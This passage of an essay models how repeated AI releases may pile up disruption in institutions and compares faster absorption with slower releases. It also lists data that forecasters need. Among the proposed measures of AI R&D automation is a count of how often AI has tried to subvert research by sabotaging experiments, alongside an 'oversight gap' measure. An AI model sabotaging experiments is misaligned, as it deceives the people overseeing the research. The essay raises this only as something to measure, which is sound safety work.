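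People also act on what they expect. Employers may stop training beginners before AI can do the work, and a government may prepare early enough to reduce the damage. Measuring disruption only from the AI's release date misses both effects. By default, GATE's planner knows exactly how automation will unfold. In an optional version, the planner starts out unsure whether automation will stall and learns as results come in, which is closer to how investors behave. Workers don't anticipate automation in either version.

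Finally, society influences AI development. In Davidson's model and in GATE, it mostly speeds AI up, because economic growth funds more chips. Regulation and local opposition to data centres can slow it down. In an invented example, governments lengthen the one-year interval between releases by three months for every unit of strain above 3. The peak stock then settles at about 4.0 units instead of 4.8, with a release every 15 months. A forecast that omits this response could predict more strain than voters would allow. But the response might come too late, or revenue might shorten the intervals faster than regulation lengthens them.

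### Faster absorption or slower releases

The repeated-disruption model can compare two policies. With yearly releases and an absorption time of 36 months, the stock peaks at 4.8 units. The peak falls to 2.7 if retraining and better-staffed institutions halve the absorption time to 18 months, or if regulators double the interval between releases to 24 months.

The results are equal because both policies raise the ratio of release interval to absorption time, which sets the long-run stock, from one-third to two-thirds. Under either policy, the stock then falls from 2.7 to 1.7 units between releases, over one year with faster absorption and two years with slower releases. Faster absorption also lowers the peak sooner, to 3.0 units four years after the change, compared with 3.6 with slower releases.

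The policies would have different effects if the threshold were 2 units. Strain is above that level 65% of the time under both, but spells last about 8 months with faster absorption and 16 months with slower releases. An institution that can survive at most a year of continuous overload needs faster absorption. If every crossing of the threshold carries the same small risk of permanent collapse, slower releases are safer because they halve the number of crossings.

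Slower releases also delay any benefits from AI. If each generation let hospitals save another 1,000 lives a year, yearly releases would save 45,000 lives over ten years, while releases every two years would save 20,000. Faster absorption keeps those benefits but costs money, and nobody knows whether governments could halve the time that courts or occupations need to adapt.

The size of each release matters too. If companies respond to a longer interval between releases by putting two years of progress into each one, each brings two units of disruption and the peak is 5.4, higher than before. A rule that lengthens the interval therefore helps only if it also slows progress.

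If the intervals between releases keep shrinking, a one-time improvement in absorption soon stops being enough. If AI's help with research cuts the interval from 12 months to 3, the peak rises to 9.2 units even with an absorption time of 18 months. A fixed minimum of 24 months between equally large releases would keep the peak at 2.7 units, but companies would have a growing incentive to break the rule because they would lose more progress with each month of waiting.

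### Telling the patterns apart

The most direct evidence of whether disruption is cumulative is how far strain falls between releases. Strain returns to its starting level after each separate shock, but if disruption is cumulative, each low point is higher than the last. With yearly releases and an absorption time of 36 months, strain just before the next release is 0.8 units the first time, then 1.4, then 1.9. Researchers would have to follow the same firms or courts throughout to rule out the slow spread of a single model as the cause of the rise.

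Another sign of accumulation is a growing response to equal gains in capability. If three equal improvements in AI reduce junior hiring by 2%, 2% and then 6%, the earlier ones may have used up firms' capacity to adjust. Equal responses don't rule out accumulation, because in the simple model each release adds one unit of strain regardless of how much is already there. A response may also grow because a small gain on a benchmark makes AI reliable enough to work alone. To distinguish this from accumulated strain, researchers should compare institutions that get the same upgrade but start with different amounts of strain.

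Recovery may also slow down before a sudden break. In the earlier example of rate-induced tipping, the institution could keep up with at most one unit of change a year. When conditions change by 0.36 units a year, half of any small extra setback disappears in 0.9 years. This takes 1.4 years at 0.75 units and 3.5 years at 0.96. At 0.96, the institution still appears to be coping, but it takes four times as long to recover as it did at 0.36. This warning would come too late if the pace suddenly jumped from 0.36 to 2.

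Failures that spread across sectors would support Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harm, provided they spread because one sector depends on another. If software repairs fall behind in March and hospitals that use the unrepaired software start to fail in June, the first disruption probably caused the second. But if hospitals and banks both have trouble on the day a new model comes out, the model probably caused both problems.

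A lengthening backlog means that work is arriving faster than an institution can finish it. But the length of the queue can be misleading if the institution is turning work away. While curl was closed to reports in July 2026, the unreported flaws were still there. A good measure would include refused work, the age of the oldest unfinished cases and the hours staff work.

### The data that forecasters need

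AI companies hold much of the evidence about the self-improvement loop. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research, how fast AI is improving and whether people can still oversee the work. Several would directly improve a forecast:

- how much less computing power AI needs each year to reach the same performance
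- how a company divides its computing power between research activities, and how much of its research budget goes on computing
- how human researchers spend their time, and how many researchers there are
- how often AI's work turns out to be defective at each level of human checking
- how often AI has tried to subvert the research, for instance by sabotaging experiments
- which actions AI may take without human approval, and how companies use it in major decisions

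The measures are most useful together. If the share of defective code stayed at 2% while the amount of code rose eightfold, people would have eight times as many defects to find. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. A growing gap would mean that laboratories were failing to absorb the effects of their own models.

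*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) considers headcount, computing use and the computing share of spending fairly easy to report, whereas tracing defects after the event takes the most effort. It suggests that companies report commercially sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry totals. The paper finds that Anthropic and OpenAI already report some similar measures, but that neither has proposed a level at which those measures would trigger limits on AI research.

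Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would be more informative than the share of code it writes.

The 14 measures omit the generation time and life outside the laboratories. Forecasters also need to know when each model began to help build the next, and when firms, schools and hospitals adopted each model. To forecast the social effects, they need several years of data from the same institutions on hiring, waiting times and people's skills without AI.

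### Estimates, guesses and how to report them

| Part of the forecast | Available evidence | Still mostly a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time | Release dates and some training dates | How much each model helped to build the next |
| Diffusion delay | Surveys of firms and workers | How quickly agents will spread |
| Effect by sector | Jobs data, mainly for young office workers | Effects on schools, courts and politics |
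| Absorption time | Past changes in jobs and local economies | Times for most other institutions |
| Correlation between sectors | Similarity of jobs exposed to AI | Chance that institutions fail together |
| Thresholds | Staff capacity in a few organisations | Limits of public trust or political stability |
| Irreversible losses | Long-term earnings after past shocks | Lasting loss of skills or human control |
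| Anticipation | Bond prices | How expectations change hiring and study |
| Society's influence on AI | Revenue, investment and cancelled projects | Future regulation and opposition |

Forecasters usually handle uncertain parameters by running a model many times with different values, and the results depend on how they choose those values. The AI Futures Project correlates some of its parameters because AI that improves quickly at coding would probably improve quickly at research taste too. Doublings are each at least 30% shorter than the last in 17% of all its simulations, but in 35% of those where superhuman coding arrives in 2027. Choosing each value independently would make an early and very fast takeoff look less likely than it is under the project's assumptions.

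Running more simulations can't correct a mistake in a model's equations. The model behind *AI 2027* assumed that software progress would not get harder, and its code contained an error. Fixing these and other problems made the project's median date for full coding automation three to five years later, and the project says improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. *GATE* similarly warns that trying different parameter values can't fully make up for its simplified treatment of workers or markets. Forecasters should therefore run models with different structures and publish each model's results before combining them. They should also separate a model's output from their own adjustments, as Davidson and Lifland do, so that readers can see how much of the forecast is personal judgement.

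An honest forecast might have to give a wide range. In the repeated-disruption model, intervals of 6 to 24 months between releases and absorption times of 18 months to ten years put the long-run peak anywhere from 1.7 to 29 units. Reporting only the middle value of 4.8 would hide the fact that the peak could be well below or far above an institution's threshold of 5. Varying only the interval, with absorption time fixed at 36 months, gives 2.7 to 9.2 units, while varying only the absorption time, with yearly releases, gives 2.7 to 14.9. Over these ranges, measuring how fast institutions adjust would therefore narrow the forecast more than measuring how often new models arrive.
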